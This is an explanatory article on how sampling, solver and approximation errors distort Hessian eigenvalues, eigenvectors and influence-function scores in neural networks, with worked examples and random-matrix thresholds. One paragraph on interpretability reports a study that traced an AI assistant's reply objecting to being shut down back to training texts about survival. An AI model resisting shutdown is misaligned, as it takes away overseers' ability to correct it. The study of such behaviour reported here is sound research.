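# How estimation noise affects Hessian spectra, influence functions and sharpness measures

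## What are curvature-based methods, and where does noise enter them?

Curvature-based methods study a trained neural network through the second derivatives of its loss. The loss measures how badly the network's outputs fit a set of data, and training adjusts the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) to reduce it. The second derivatives describe how the loss curves around the point where training stopped. Researchers use them to trace a model's behaviour back to particular training examples, to pick out meaningful directions in weight space, and to describe how steep or flat the loss is around a solution. A modern network has too many weights to write out all its second derivatives, so most of this work relies on estimates made with approximate algorithms, often from a fraction of the data. Errors in these estimates can look like real features of the network, hide real ones, or change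 which training examples appear responsible for an output.

### Loss, gradient and Hessian

Consider a model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, which predicts a number from two inputs as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its loss on one example is half the squared gap between the prediction and the right answer, and its training loss is the average over the training set. Let that set have four examples. A and B both have inputs (2, 0), with right answers 3 and 1. C and D both have inputs (0, 0.5), with right answers 1 and 0. The best fit is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, and the training loss around it is

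L(w) = 0.3125 + (w₁ − 1)² + 0.0625 (w₂ − 1)²

The gradient is the vector of first derivatives, here 2(w₁ − 1) and 0.125(w₂ − 1). It points in the direction the loss rises fastest, and it is zero at the best fit. The Hessian, written H, is the matrix of second derivatives. For this model it has 2 and 0.125 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the loss curves sixteen times as sharply along w₁ as along w₂.

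Usually the weights interact, so H also has nonzero entries off the diagonal. If H had 2 in both diagonal places and 1 in the other two, the curvature would be 3 when both weights move by the same amount in the same direction and 1 when they move by the same amount in opposite directions. These two directions are the eigenvectors of H. Multiplying an eigenvector by H only rescales it, and the scale factor is its eigenvalue μ, which equals the curvature in that direction. From a minimum, a step of length s along an eigenvector raises the loss by about μs²/2. A negative μ means the loss bends downwards, as it can when training stops short of a minimum.

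The Hessian of a network with ten million weights has ten million eigenvalues, which vary widely in size. In small two-layer classifiers, Sagun and colleagues found a bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a few outliers clearly separated from it, roughly one fewer than the number of classes. In *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) measured the eigenvalues of networks with more than ten million weights and confirmed many, but not all, of those observations. The outliers attract attention because their few directions account for so much of the curvature.

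Sharpness measures how fast the loss rises around the trained weights. The most common measures are the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and its trace, the sum of all its eigenvalues. Researchers often use sharpness to compare basins, which are connected regions of low loss around a solution, but some sharpness measures change when the weights are rescaled in a way that leaves the network's function unchanged. The local learning coefficient, a newer alternative, measures how the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as the allowed loss falls.

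### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how an output would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. Take an output f and a training example z with loss ℓ. When z leaves a training set of n examples, the predicted change in f is

Δf ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(w)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, w)

The rightmost factor, the training gradient ∇ℓ, is the pull that z exerts on the weights. At a minimum, the gradients of all examples sum to zero, so removing z leaves the rest out of balance by that amount. The inverse Hessian converts this imbalance into a change in the weights by dividing its component along each eigenvector by μ, so the weights move far in flat directions and little in sharply curved ones. The test gradient ∇f then converts the change in the weights into a change in output. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) points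 out that influence is largest when both gradients lie along a direction of small curvature.

For the two-weight model, let the output be its prediction on the test input (1, 1), which is 2. The table compares removing A with removing C.

| | Example A | Example C |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the example's loss | (−2, 0) | (0, −0.25) |
| Curvature along that gradient | 2 | 0.125 |
| Predicted change in output on removal | −0.25 | −0.50 |
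| Actual change after refitting | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| Predicted change with damping λ = 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

C's gradient is one eighth the size of A's, but its influence is twice as large because it acts on a weight that the other examples hardly constrain. The leave-one-out effect, which is the actual change after refitting, is double the prediction here. The formula extrapolates linearly from a small change, and removing one of the only two examples that determine a weight is a large one. In linear regression, the gap between the predicted and actual effects closes as each example's share of the data shrinks.

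Damping means adding a positive constant λ to every eigenvalue before inverting. Networks need it because many of their eigenvalues are close to zero and some are negative, which makes the plain inverse unstable or undefined. But the choice of λ can reorder the scores even without noise. With λ = 0.5, the curvatures become 2.5 and 0.625, and A overtakes C.

Sources also use different sign conventions for influence scores. The tutorial *Influence Functions and the Hessian Estimation* measures how removing a training example changes the test loss, so a positive score means the example is helpful. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) measures the effect of giving an example more weight, so a positive score means the example is harmful.

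### Where the methods came from and what people use them for

Hampel, Cook and others developed influence functions in robust statistics in the 1970s and 1980s to find data points that distort a fit. The data sets were tiny; one study from 1980 had 24 observations and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang (2017) brought the technique to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. For each test output, they solve once for the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient, without forming H. This solve is slow, but they reuse its result for the whole training set by taking its dot product with each training gradient.

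"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" reports that influence estimates closely matched the effects of leave-one-out retraining for a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. For a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged, using damping of 0.01, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 across the 100 most influential examples. This is encouraging, but the network was very small, and retraining started from the already trained weights, which is easier to predict than training from scratch. Later tests on larger networks often found much weaker agreement.

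The largest early application of influence functions in interpretability, the study of how models come to produce their outputs, was *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), which applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. One query was a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. The training sequences ranked most influential for a model with 810 million parameters shared little with the reply except short strings of words, while those for the largest model shared themes with it, such as a computer's loneliness or a struggle to survive. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) presents this approach as a top-down complement to mechanistic interpretability, which works upwards from individual units and circuits.

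The approach is in current use. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) applies it to the training sentences that support a model's grammatical generalisations. *Under the Influence* (2026) evaluates it for language-model pretraining and notes that, even without noise, a training text may score highly because of a feature that merely occurs alongside the one under study.

Retraining once per example takes too much compute to check scores at scale, so Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS) in *TRAK*. The evaluator draws random, equal-sized subsets of the training data and trains a model on each. Adding up the influence scores of the examples in a subset gives a predicted output for that subset's model. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs across the subsets, averaged over test examples. Park and colleagues say it requires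 100 to 500 retrained models.

### Working with a matrix too large to store

The Hessian of a ten-million-weight network has 10¹⁴ entries, which take up about 400 terabytes in single precision. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector is much easier than storing it. The Hessian-vector product Hv is the gradient of the dot product of v with the loss gradient, so standard automatic differentiation software can compute it directly. Dangel, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite measurements in which computing Hv took two to four times as long as computing a gradient.

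Lanczos iteration estimates eigenvalues of H from such products. It starts from a random unit vector q₁, computes Hq₁, and records the overlap of the result with q₁. It then subtracts the part along q₁, records the length of what remains, and rescales the remainder to length one to get q₂. It repeats these steps from q₂ onward, each time subtracting the parts along all the vectors so far. After m steps, the recorded numbers form a small m × m matrix whose eigenvalues approximate some of the eigenvalues of H.

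In the two-weight model, starting from equal parts of w₁ and w₂, one step gives the estimate 1.0625, the average of the two true curvatures. A second step gives both curvatures exactly, 2 and 0.125. A large network would need millions of steps for an exact answer, but researchers typically run about a hundred. Well-separated eigenvalues at the ends of the spectrum converge first, so Lanczos can resolve the leading outliers one by one but shows the bulk only as a smoothed density. To estimate that density, researchers average over several random starting vectors, which is called stochastic Lanczos quadrature. Ghorbani and colleagues checked this procedure on a network with 15,910 weights, small enough for an exact calculation. With 90 steps and 10 starting vectors, the total area between the estimated and exact density curves was about 0.0012. The algorithm can therefore estimate the spectrum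 of whatever matrix it is given very accurately.

Influence functions require H⁻¹, and researchers often replace H with something easier to invert. The Gauss-Newton matrix drops the network's own second derivatives and keeps only the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs. For the usual convex losses, it has no negative eigenvalues. For a linear model it equals H, and for language models with the standard cross-entropy loss it equals the Fisher information matrix, which averages outer products of gradients over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. The empirical Fisher is a different matrix that uses the real training labels instead, which is convenient because training computes those gradients anyway.

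K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix in a form small enough to invert. It ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, it treats the incoming activations as independent of the gradients at the layer's output, so two small matrices can replace one large one. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a block of 10¹² entries shrinks to two matrices of a million entries each. EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues used, keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but re-estimates each eigenvalue as the average squared gradient along that eigenvector.

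### Four sources of error

The most familiar source of noise is the sampling of data. Suppose the four training examples were drawn independently from a population in which the inputs (2, 0) and (0, 0.5) are equally common. Four such draws reproduce the population curvatures of 2 and 0.125 only 6 times in 16. Twice in 16, one kind of input is missing and an eigenvalue drops to zero. More data reduces the error, but slowly. For logistic regression with d weights and n examples, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) proves a bound on the error of the average Hessian that shrinks roughly as √(d/n), so halving the bound takes four times the data. The bound requires somewhat more examples than weights, a condition that many neural networks do not meet. Samples can also be small in practice. *WinQ* (2026) estimates the Hessian spectrum of language models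 from 200,000 training tokens.

Random probes and unfinished solvers add error even when the computation uses every example. To estimate a trace, researchers multiply H by a random vector v and take the dot product of the result with v. For the matrix with 2s on the diagonal and 1s off it, the probe (1, 1) gives 6 and the probe (1, −1) gives 2, while the true trace is 4. This error averages out over many probes. The error from an unfinished solver is more systematic. LiSSA, the stochastic solver that Koh and Liang used, builds H⁻¹v as a sum of ever smaller corrections. Run on the exact two-weight Hessian with a step size of 0.5, it gets the steep direction right immediately, but after ten steps it reaches only half the correct value in the flat direction. Stopping early therefore acts much like damping. LiSSA also draws a new batch of data at each step, which adds data-sampling error.

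Structural approximation introduces a bias that more data does not remove. In the two-weight model, the empirical Fisher averages the squared gradients of all four examples and gives 2 along w₁, which is correct, but 0.03125 along w₂, where the true curvature is 0.125. The calculation involves no randomness, so repeating the same data a thousand times would not change the result. In language models the bias can be large. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, computed spectra of the true Hessian for models with up to 100 billion parameters. They report that block-diagonal approximations, which ignore interactions between blocks of weights as K-FAC does between layers, can have errors as large as the quantity itself and can point in the wrong directions. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC's error is smaller than LiSSA's for large models, but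 their derivation assumes that EK-FAC has the true eigenvectors, so it leaves out the error in direction.

Randomness in training is a different kind of noise because it changes the weights at which curvature is measured. Two runs with different starting weights or data order end at different solutions, each with its own Hessian and influence scores. Even an exact calculation at one solution does not remove this variation. The randomness also affects attempts to check influence scores by retraining, since a model retrained without an example differs from the original partly because the example is missing and partly by chance.

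A single method can combine several of these errors. TRAK, the attribution method that Park and colleagues introduced along with the LDS, treats the network as linear and compresses its gradients by random projection. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that treating the network as linear causes substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from the rest, whereas using too few random projections can make TRAK miss those examples.

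### Which Hessian is the target?

The error in a Hessian estimate depends on which Hessian is being estimated, and there are at least two candidates. The training-loss Hessian averages over the examples in the training set. At fixed weights, a calculation that uses all the training data has no data-sampling error, though dropout and random data augmentation still add randomness unless they are switched off, as Dangel and colleagues warn. The population Hessian averages over the whole distribution the data came from. Nobody has that distribution, so every estimate of this Hessian contains sampling error, even one that uses the full training set. Granziol, Zohren and Roberts (2020), in *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size*, distinguish both from the batch Hessian, which is computed from a small random subset and is what many studies use.

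Which Hessian to estimate depends on the question. The influence formula is about the minimum of the training loss, so it uses the training-loss Hessian. Studies often estimate that Hessian from a sample of the training data to save compute, but they could in principle avoid the sampling error by using all of it. A claim about how the model will behave on new data concerns the Hessian of the population loss.

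It is debatable what influence functions should predict in neural networks. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) split the gap between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into parts. Linearisation and inexact solvers accounted for little of it. Most of the gap had three other causes: the formula describes a small adjustment to the trained weights while retraining starts afresh, damping keeps the adjusted weights close to the trained ones, and the trained weights may not be at a minimum. They proposed a different target, the proximal Bregman response function, which is the result of reweighting one example while penalties keep the weights and predictions near those of the trained network. Grosse and colleagues adopted it. A mismatch between influence estimates and retraining is therefore not enough to show that the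 estimates are noisy.

A direction is spurious if it is an eigenvector that stands out in the estimated matrix but has no counterpart in the target matrix, and hidden if it stands out in the target but cannot be found in the estimate. Suppose one of 1,000 training examples has an input of 100 on a weight that no other example uses. In a linear model with the squared loss, that example alone creates an eigenvalue of 10. If such inputs occur once in a million examples in the population, the population curvature along that weight is 0.01. The direction is therefore real when the target is the training-loss Hessian, where it matters for influence scores, but spurious when the target is the population Hessian. An estimate from a random tenth of the training set would usually miss the example, so the direction would be hidden. When a direction comes from many weak contributions instead of one strong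 one, whether it can be detected depends on how large its outlier eigenvalue is relative to the noise, and random matrix theory gives the thresholds.

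## When does noise create a false direction or hide a real one?

Any estimated Hessian equals the target matrix H plus an error matrix E. How much damage E does depends partly on its size and partly on how closely the eigenvalues of H are spaced. Classical perturbation theory bounds the worst-case damage for an error of a given size. Random matrix theory assumes that the error is random and gives the typical outcome, including the strength below which noise hides a real direction.

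### Why eigenvectors are more fragile than eigenvalues

A standard measure of the size of E is its operator norm ‖E‖, the largest factor by which E can stretch a vector. For a symmetric matrix, this equals the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. By Weyl's inequality, when the eigenvalues of H and of the estimate are each sorted from largest to smallest, every estimated eigenvalue lies within ‖E‖ of the true eigenvalue at the same position.

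Eigenvectors have no such protection. For a small error, the estimated version of eigenvector vᵢ is approximately

v̂ᵢ ≈ vᵢ + Σⱼ [vⱼᵀ E vᵢ / (μᵢ − μⱼ)] vⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other eigenvectors. Each term tilts vᵢ towards another eigenvector vⱼ. The numerator is the part of the error that couples the two directions, and the denominator is the gap between their eigenvalues. The matching first-order change in the eigenvalue is vᵢᵀEvᵢ, which has no denominator. A close neighbour therefore magnifies the error in an eigenvector but not, to first order, the error in its eigenvalue.

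Suppose H is diagonal with entries 1.0 and 0.9, and the error adds 0.1 to both off-diagonal entries. The eigenvalues become 1.062 and 0.838, so each moves by about 0.06, within Weyl's bound of 0.1. But the eigenvectors rotate by about 32 degrees. The table applies the same error to pairs of eigenvalues with different gaps.

| True eigenvalues | Shift in each eigenvalue | Actual turn of the eigenvectors | First-order estimate | Davis-Kahan bound |
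|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.1 | 0.01 | 6° | 6° | 13° |
| 1.0 and 0.5 | 0.02 | 11° | 11° | 24° |
| 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.06 | 32° | 45° | none |
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.10 | 45° | undefined | none |

In the last row, the turn would still be 45 degrees if the off-diagonal error were a millionth instead of a tenth. When two eigenvalues are equal, any two perpendicular directions in their plane are equally good eigenvectors, and even a tiny error determines which pair the estimate gives. Eigenvalues in the bulk of a Hessian are so closely spaced that their individual eigenvectors mean little even when the estimate is good.

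The last column comes from the Davis-Kahan theorem, which bounds the angle θ between a true eigenvector and its estimate. In its original form, the theorem uses the distance between a true eigenvalue and the neighbouring estimated ones, so a user must first show that noise has not closed that distance. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, proved a version that uses only the true eigenvalues:

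sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / gap

Here the gap is the distance from the true eigenvalue to the nearest other true eigenvalue. For the eigenvalues 1.0 and 0.9, the right-hand side is 2, which is no constraint because a sine never exceeds 1. But the original form limits the turn to 38 degrees in this case.

Yu and colleagues give an example in which the bound, including its factor of 2, is essentially exact. Suppose the true eigenvalues are 3 and 1, and the error lowers the 3 to slightly below 2 and raises the 1 to 2. The two directions then swap places in the ranking, so the leading eigenvector turns by 90 degrees. The norm of this error is only just above half the gap between the true eigenvalues.

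The space spanned by a group of eigenvectors can be stable even when the individual eigenvectors are not. In the 32-degree example, both eigenvectors turn within the same plane, and the plane itself does not move. Yu and colleagues prove a bound on how far such a space can turn, which depends on the gap between the group's eigenvalues and all the others. If the true eigenvalues are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and the error has norm 0.02, the leading eigenvector could turn by as much as 24 degrees, but the plane of the first two can tilt by at most about 4 degrees. A claim about the space that several outlier eigenvectors span therefore requires much less accuracy than a claim about one of them.

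### The detection threshold

Weyl's inequality and the Davis-Kahan bound allow for the worst possible error. Liu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Geometric bias in eigenspace perturbation under random heterogeneous noise*, note that these bounds are sharp for arbitrary errors but can be too loose for random ones. In a high-dimensional matrix, random noise spreads over so many directions that very little of it couples any given pair.

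In the simplest model, the true Hessian has curvature s along one direction u and zero curvature in every perpendicular direction. The error is a random symmetric matrix whose entries on and above the diagonal are independent, with mean zero and variance σ²/d, where d is the number of weights. For large d, the eigenvalues of the noise alone fill the interval from −2σ to 2σ, with a semicircular density. The noise therefore creates apparent curvature of up to 2σ, positive or negative, in directions that are truly flat.

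Whether u stands out from this bulk depends on an equation that Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, use to explain the threshold. Call the noise eigenvalues ν₁ to ν_d. Since u has nothing to do with the noise, it overlaps about equally with every noise eigenvector. An eigenvalue z of the estimated matrix can then lie outside the bulk only if

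(1/d) Σₖ 1/(z − νₖ) ≈ 1/s

For very large z, the left-hand side is close to zero. It grows as z comes down towards the bulk, but few noise eigenvalues lie near the edge, so it reaches only 1/σ there. If s is smaller than σ, the right-hand side is larger than 1/σ and the equation has no solution, so no outlier appears. If s is larger than σ, the solution is

z = s + σ²/s

and the squared overlap between the outlier's eigenvector and u is 1 − σ²/s².

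This change of behaviour is the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché (BBP) transition, named after the mathematicians who described it for complex Gaussian data in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. Physicists had already encountered it in disordered magnets. The table gives the predictions for a large matrix.

| True strength s | Largest estimated eigenvalue | Squared overlap with u | Angle from u |
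|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9σ | 2.00σ (edge of the bulk) | 0 | 90° |
| 1.25σ | 2.05σ | 0.36 | 53° |
| 2σ | 2.50σ | 0.75 | 30° |
| 5σ | 5.20σ | 0.96 | 12° |

At 0.9σ the direction is hidden. The estimate still contains it, but spread across many bulk eigenvectors, and the leading eigenvector is no closer to u than a random vector would be. At 1.25σ an outlier appears, only 2.5 percent beyond the edge. A real direction causes this outlier, but only 36 percent of its eigenvector's squared length lies along u, so detecting the outlier does not accurately recover the direction.

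The outlier's eigenvalue z is also larger than its true strength s, by 64 percent when s is 1.25σ and by 25 percent when s is 2σ. If σ is known, solving the formula for s corrects this, giving s = (z + √(z² − 4σ²))/2. For example, an outlier observed at 2.5σ has a true strength of 2σ, and its eigenvector is about 30 degrees from the true direction.

The worst-case bounds are much more pessimistic than these results. The noise has norm 2σ and the gap is s, so the Davis-Kahan bound is 4σ/s, which gives no information until s exceeds 4σ. At s = 10σ, it allows an angle of up to 24 degrees, but the actual angle is about 6 degrees. Weyl's inequality allows the eigenvalue to move by up to 2σ, but it actually moves by 0.1σ. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) cites a result that, under some assumptions, Gaussian noise makes the leading eigenvector completely random once the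 noise norm reaches the top true eigenvalue. In this model, that would apply to any s up to 2σ, which is too pessimistic because the squared overlap is still 0.56 at s = 1.5σ.

More data can reveal a direction that noise had hidden. If the noise variance is inversely proportional to batch size, as Baskerville assumes in *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), quadrupling the data halves the noise scale σ. A direction with a true eigenvalue of 0.9 times the old σ would then be at 1.8 times the new one. Its estimated eigenvalue would be clear of the bulk, and its estimated eigenvector would be about 34 degrees from the true direction.

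When the target has several true directions of different strengths, each strength must exceed σ separately. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also prove that in the large-matrix limit, the outlier eigenvector from one direction has no overlap with the other true directions. The two close eigenvectors in the 32-degree example mixed badly because the whole error coupled them. In a large random matrix, only a tiny part of the noise couples any two given directions. For example, with true strengths of 1.0 and 0.9, a million weights and σ = 0.1, the noise norm is 0.2, twice the gap between the strengths, but the part that couples the two directions is typically about 0.0001. They mix by less than a tenth of a degree, while each tilts by about 6 degrees into the bulk.

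### Large eigenvalues from too few samples

The symmetric model suits errors that are as likely to lower the curvature as to raise it. Sampling error has a different pattern when the matrix is an average of outer products, as the Gauss-Newton matrix and the empirical Fisher are. A simple example is linear regression with the squared loss, where the Hessian is the average of xxᵀ over the inputs x. If the d coordinates of x are independent, with mean zero and variance one, the population Hessian is the identity matrix and the curvature is 1 in every direction.

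When the number of inputs n and their dimension d are both large, with c = d/n, the nonzero eigenvalues of the sample Hessian fill the interval from (1 − √c)² to (1 + √c)² (the Marchenko-Pastur law).

| Dimensions per sample (c) | Lower end of the interval | Upper end | Share of eigenvalues that are exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.81 | 1.21 | none |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | none |
| 100 | 81 | 121 | 99% |

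Even with 100 samples per dimension, the estimated eigenvalues spread about 20 percent on either side of their true value of 1. With 1,000 samples and 100,000 weights, or 100 dimensions per sample, no estimated eigenvalue is near 1. A researcher would find 1,000 directions with curvatures of about 100 and 99,000 that appear perfectly flat. If the target is the population Hessian, all of that structure is spurious.

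Geometry explains both numbers. Each outer product xxᵀ has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so an average of 1,000 of them has at most 1,000, which is the rank limit. Each input x has a squared length of about 100,000, and in so many dimensions any two inputs are almost perpendicular. *PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context* (2009) describes such inputs as lying near the corners of a regular simplex, the high-dimensional counterpart of an equilateral triangle. Each input therefore contributes a nearly separate direction, with curvature of about 100,000/1,000 = 100. The total curvature is right, but it is concentrated in the 1 percent of dimensions that the sample spans. The eigenvectors are mixtures of the inputs drawn, so a new sample would give an almost entirely different set.

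The rank limit applies beyond linear regression. A Gauss-Newton matrix for a model with one output has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as there are examples, and a model with k outputs can have up to k times as many. With ten million weights, one output and 10,000 examples, at least 99.9 percent of the eigenvalues are zero regardless of the population distribution. The limit does not apply to the full Hessian, because it also contains the network's second derivatives. For the training-loss Hessian, computed from every training example, the zeros and the large eigenvalues are correct.

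A true direction must be very strong to stand out from the noise in such a small sample. If one direction has a true curvature of m and all the others have a curvature of 1, the formulas of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi give a threshold of m = 1 + √c, which is 11 when c = 100.

| True curvature m (others 1, c = 100) | Largest estimated eigenvalue | Angle from the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 121 (edge of the bulk) | 90° |
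| 21 | 126 | 69° |
| 101 | 202 | 45° |
| 901 | 1,001 | 18° |

A direction ten times as curved as any other is completely hidden, and one a hundred times as curved comes out 45 degrees off. *Surprising Asymptotic Conical Structure in Critical Sample Eigen-Directions* (2013) describes this pattern with the ratio d/(nm). As d grows, the estimated eigenvector converges to the true one if the ratio shrinks to zero, and ends up at right angles to it if the ratio grows without limit. If the ratio settles at a positive constant, the estimate stays at a fixed angle to the true eigenvector, somewhere on a cone around it. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) repeats Johnstone and Paul's names for these effects, which are eigenvalue spreading, eigenvalue bias and eigenvector inconsistency, and calls the last perhaps the least recognised.

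Measuring the curvature along a direction chosen in advance is far easier. The same 1,000 samples that gave a top eigenvalue of 121 instead of 1 would estimate the curvature along any fixed direction to within about 4 percent. The large errors come from searching 100,000 dimensions for the direction that looks most curved in the sample. An eigenvalue calculation cannot find the hidden direction u, but someone who already had a candidate for u could still measure the curvature along it.

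So far, the spurious eigenvalues have formed a continuous band with no outliers. An isolated spurious eigenvalue requires some unevenness among the samples, but a small amount is enough. In units where the true curvature is 1, adding a single outer product to a sample Hessian of this kind creates an outlier if the outer product's strength exceeds c + √c. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) uses this threshold for weight matrices. When c is 100, the threshold is 110. An ordinary sample adds an outer product of strength 100, so it stays in the band. Because strength depends on squared length, a sample whose input is only 5 percent longer than the others reaches the threshold.

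If one input is 1.5 times as long as the rest, it produces an eigenvalue of about 227, far above the band's upper end of 121, with an eigenvector almost parallel to that input. If long inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, the population Hessian has no such outlier. One example with an unusually large gradient would affect an empirical Fisher matrix in the same way. An eigenvalue far outside the band is therefore good evidence of a real population direction only if no single example can account for it.

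### Rotation that does not average out

In the models above, noise turns an eigenvector in a random direction, so the average over many independent estimates would point the right way. Liu and colleagues show that this fails when some rows of the matrix are noisier than others, because the estimated eigenvectors then also turn in a direction that is the same in every estimate.

The cause is a second-order effect. The error E averages to zero, but its square does not. The average of E² is a diagonal matrix R, and each diagonal entry of R is the total noise variance in one row of E. If every row is equally noisy, R is a multiple of the identity and cannot turn anything. Otherwise it can couple two true directions that are perpendicular to each other. For true eigenvectors u₁ and u₂ with positive eigenvalues μ₁ > μ₂, Liu and colleagues find that the estimate û₁ leans towards u₂ by approximately

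u₂ᵀû₁ ≈ u₂ᵀRu₁ / [μ₁(μ₁ − μ₂)]

The estimated eigenvector tilts more as the gap between the eigenvalues shrinks, as in the first-order formula. But the tilt also depends on how the noise variance is distributed across the weights, which neither ‖E‖ nor the Davis-Kahan bound captures.

Simulations tested the formula on matrices with 1,200 rows and a leading eigenvalue of 360. The true eigenvectors u₁ and u₂ were the normalised sum and difference of the first two coordinate directions. Most rows had a total noise variance of 400. The simulations raised the noise variance of the first row by Δ and lowered that of the second by the same amount, which makes u₂ᵀRu₁ equal to Δ. Taking the mean over 300 runs averaged out the random part of the rotation and left the systematic part.

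If Δ is 320, the highest value in the simulation, and the gap is 20, the formula gives a lean of 0.044, or about 2.5 degrees. This is similar to the random leakage into the bulk at the same noise level, which is about 3 degrees. With more data, this systematic lean shrinks faster than the random angle, because the lean is proportional to the noise variance and the random angle is proportional to the standard deviation. The lean therefore matters most when data are scarce or when two outliers lie close together.

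Two estimates of a direction from separate samples can agree closely and both be wrong if they share the same systematic bias, so comparing them is a weaker check. The problem is smaller for a whole group of outliers. If a study keeps every true direction that stands out, the leading bias only rotates those directions within the space they span and doesn't change the space itself. Liu and colleagues also derive a correction that removes the leading bias, but it requires the true eigenvectors. They describe a version that uses estimated eigenvectors and discuss its limitations, but leave the best way to correct real data to future work.

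Uneven noise can make a true direction easier to detect. Ferreira and Metz (2026), in *BBP transition and the leading eigenvector of the spiked Wigner model*, let the noise variance vary at random from entry to entry and derived the new detection threshold. For variances drawn from a truncated power law, the threshold did not simply rise as they changed the shape of the distribution, and uneven noise helped detection in part of the range. The average noise level alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a direction is detectable.

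### How well a Hessian estimate fits the assumptions

The results differ greatly in how much they assume.

| Result | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Weyl's inequality | Symmetric matrices |
| First-order eigenvector formula | An error much smaller than the gap |
| Davis-Kahan bound | Symmetric matrices and a gap around the eigenvalue or group |
| Threshold at s = σ | A few true directions, independent noise of equal variance in every entry, a very large matrix |
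| Marchenko-Pastur law | Independent samples with independent coordinates of equal variance, many samples and dimensions |
| Formula for systematic rotation | A few true directions well clear of the noise, independent entries, no entry that dominates its row, a sufficient gap |

Weyl's inequality and the Davis-Kahan bound apply to any Hessian estimate if the norm of its error can be bounded. The other results rely on idealized models, and a real estimate violates several of their assumptions. Its entries are not independent, since one example affects all of them. Some weights have much noisier curvature than others. The Hessian being estimated also has a bulk of small eigenvalues instead of exact zeros, so a true direction stands out only if its eigenvalue lies outside a bulk that combines real small curvature with noise.

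Some of these violations change the numerical results but not the qualitative behavior. The proofs of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi hold for a bulk of almost any shape, and the equation for the outlier keeps its form with a different average on the left-hand side. However, the proofs require that either the noise or the set of true directions has no preferred orientation. A Hessian may break this condition, since its coordinates are particular weights in particular layers. *BBP Phase Transition for a Doubly Sparse Deformed Model* (2026) extends the transition to a case where both the signal and the noise are mostly zeros and neither needs this symmetry.

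The shape of the bulk's edge matters more. Bocchi, Biroli and colleagues (2026), in *Discontinuous BBP transitions*, show that whether the overlap with the true direction grows gradually above the threshold depends on how the density of noise eigenvalues falls to zero. At the edge of a semicircle, the density falls like a square root and the overlap grows smoothly from zero. If the density falls faster than linearly, leaving a thin tail, the overlap jumps to a positive value at the threshold. In finite matrices with such an edge, informative eigenvectors also appear well below the threshold in some samples but not others. The standard formula would then underestimate how well the direction can be recovered, and failing to find a direction in one sample would be weak evidence that it is absent.

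Bocchi and colleagues find thin edges in weighted sums of outer products. A Gauss-Newton matrix for a model with one output has the same form, with each example weighted by the second derivative of its loss with respect to the output. If these weights lie between zero and some maximum, and their density falls off quadratically near the maximum, the paper's equations give a thin edge whenever there are more dimensions than samples, as is usual for neural networks. However, the paper assumes that the vectors are Gaussian and independent of the weights, and a network's gradients need not be.

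At trained weights, the hardest assumption to defend is that the noise is independent of the point where the Hessian is measured, because training chose those weights to fit the same examples that supply the curvature. Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, handle this dependence in phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a signal from measurements that have lost their signs. They find minima where the fitted weights have no overlap with the true signal but the predictions still follow the training labels closely, unlike those of random weights. Their theory predicts the Hessian's spectrum at such minima, and the predictions agreed very well with the results of gradient descent on problems with 512 weights. It also predicts when an outlier aligned with the true signal emerges. The true direction is known by construction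 in phase retrieval but not in a deep network, where evidence that an outlier is real has to come from measuring it again on other data and at other solutions.

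## Which measured Hessian directions of trained networks reproduce?

The most reproducible feature of measured Hessians is the number of outlier eigenvalues, which in image classifiers has repeatedly been about the number of classes. The space spanned by the outliers' eigenvectors reproduces fairly well in some networks. Individual eigenvectors reproduce much less well, and the most detailed measurements of them use only a few hundred images.

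### Why the outliers follow the classes

Sagun, Ghorbani and their colleagues had measured this pattern, and Papyan traced its outliers to the classes. According to Granziol and colleagues' summary of Papyan's work, the outliers come from differences between the classes' average gradients, and most of the bulk comes from variation among examples of the same class. Papyan tested this by removing components of the matrix and seeing how the spectrum changed.

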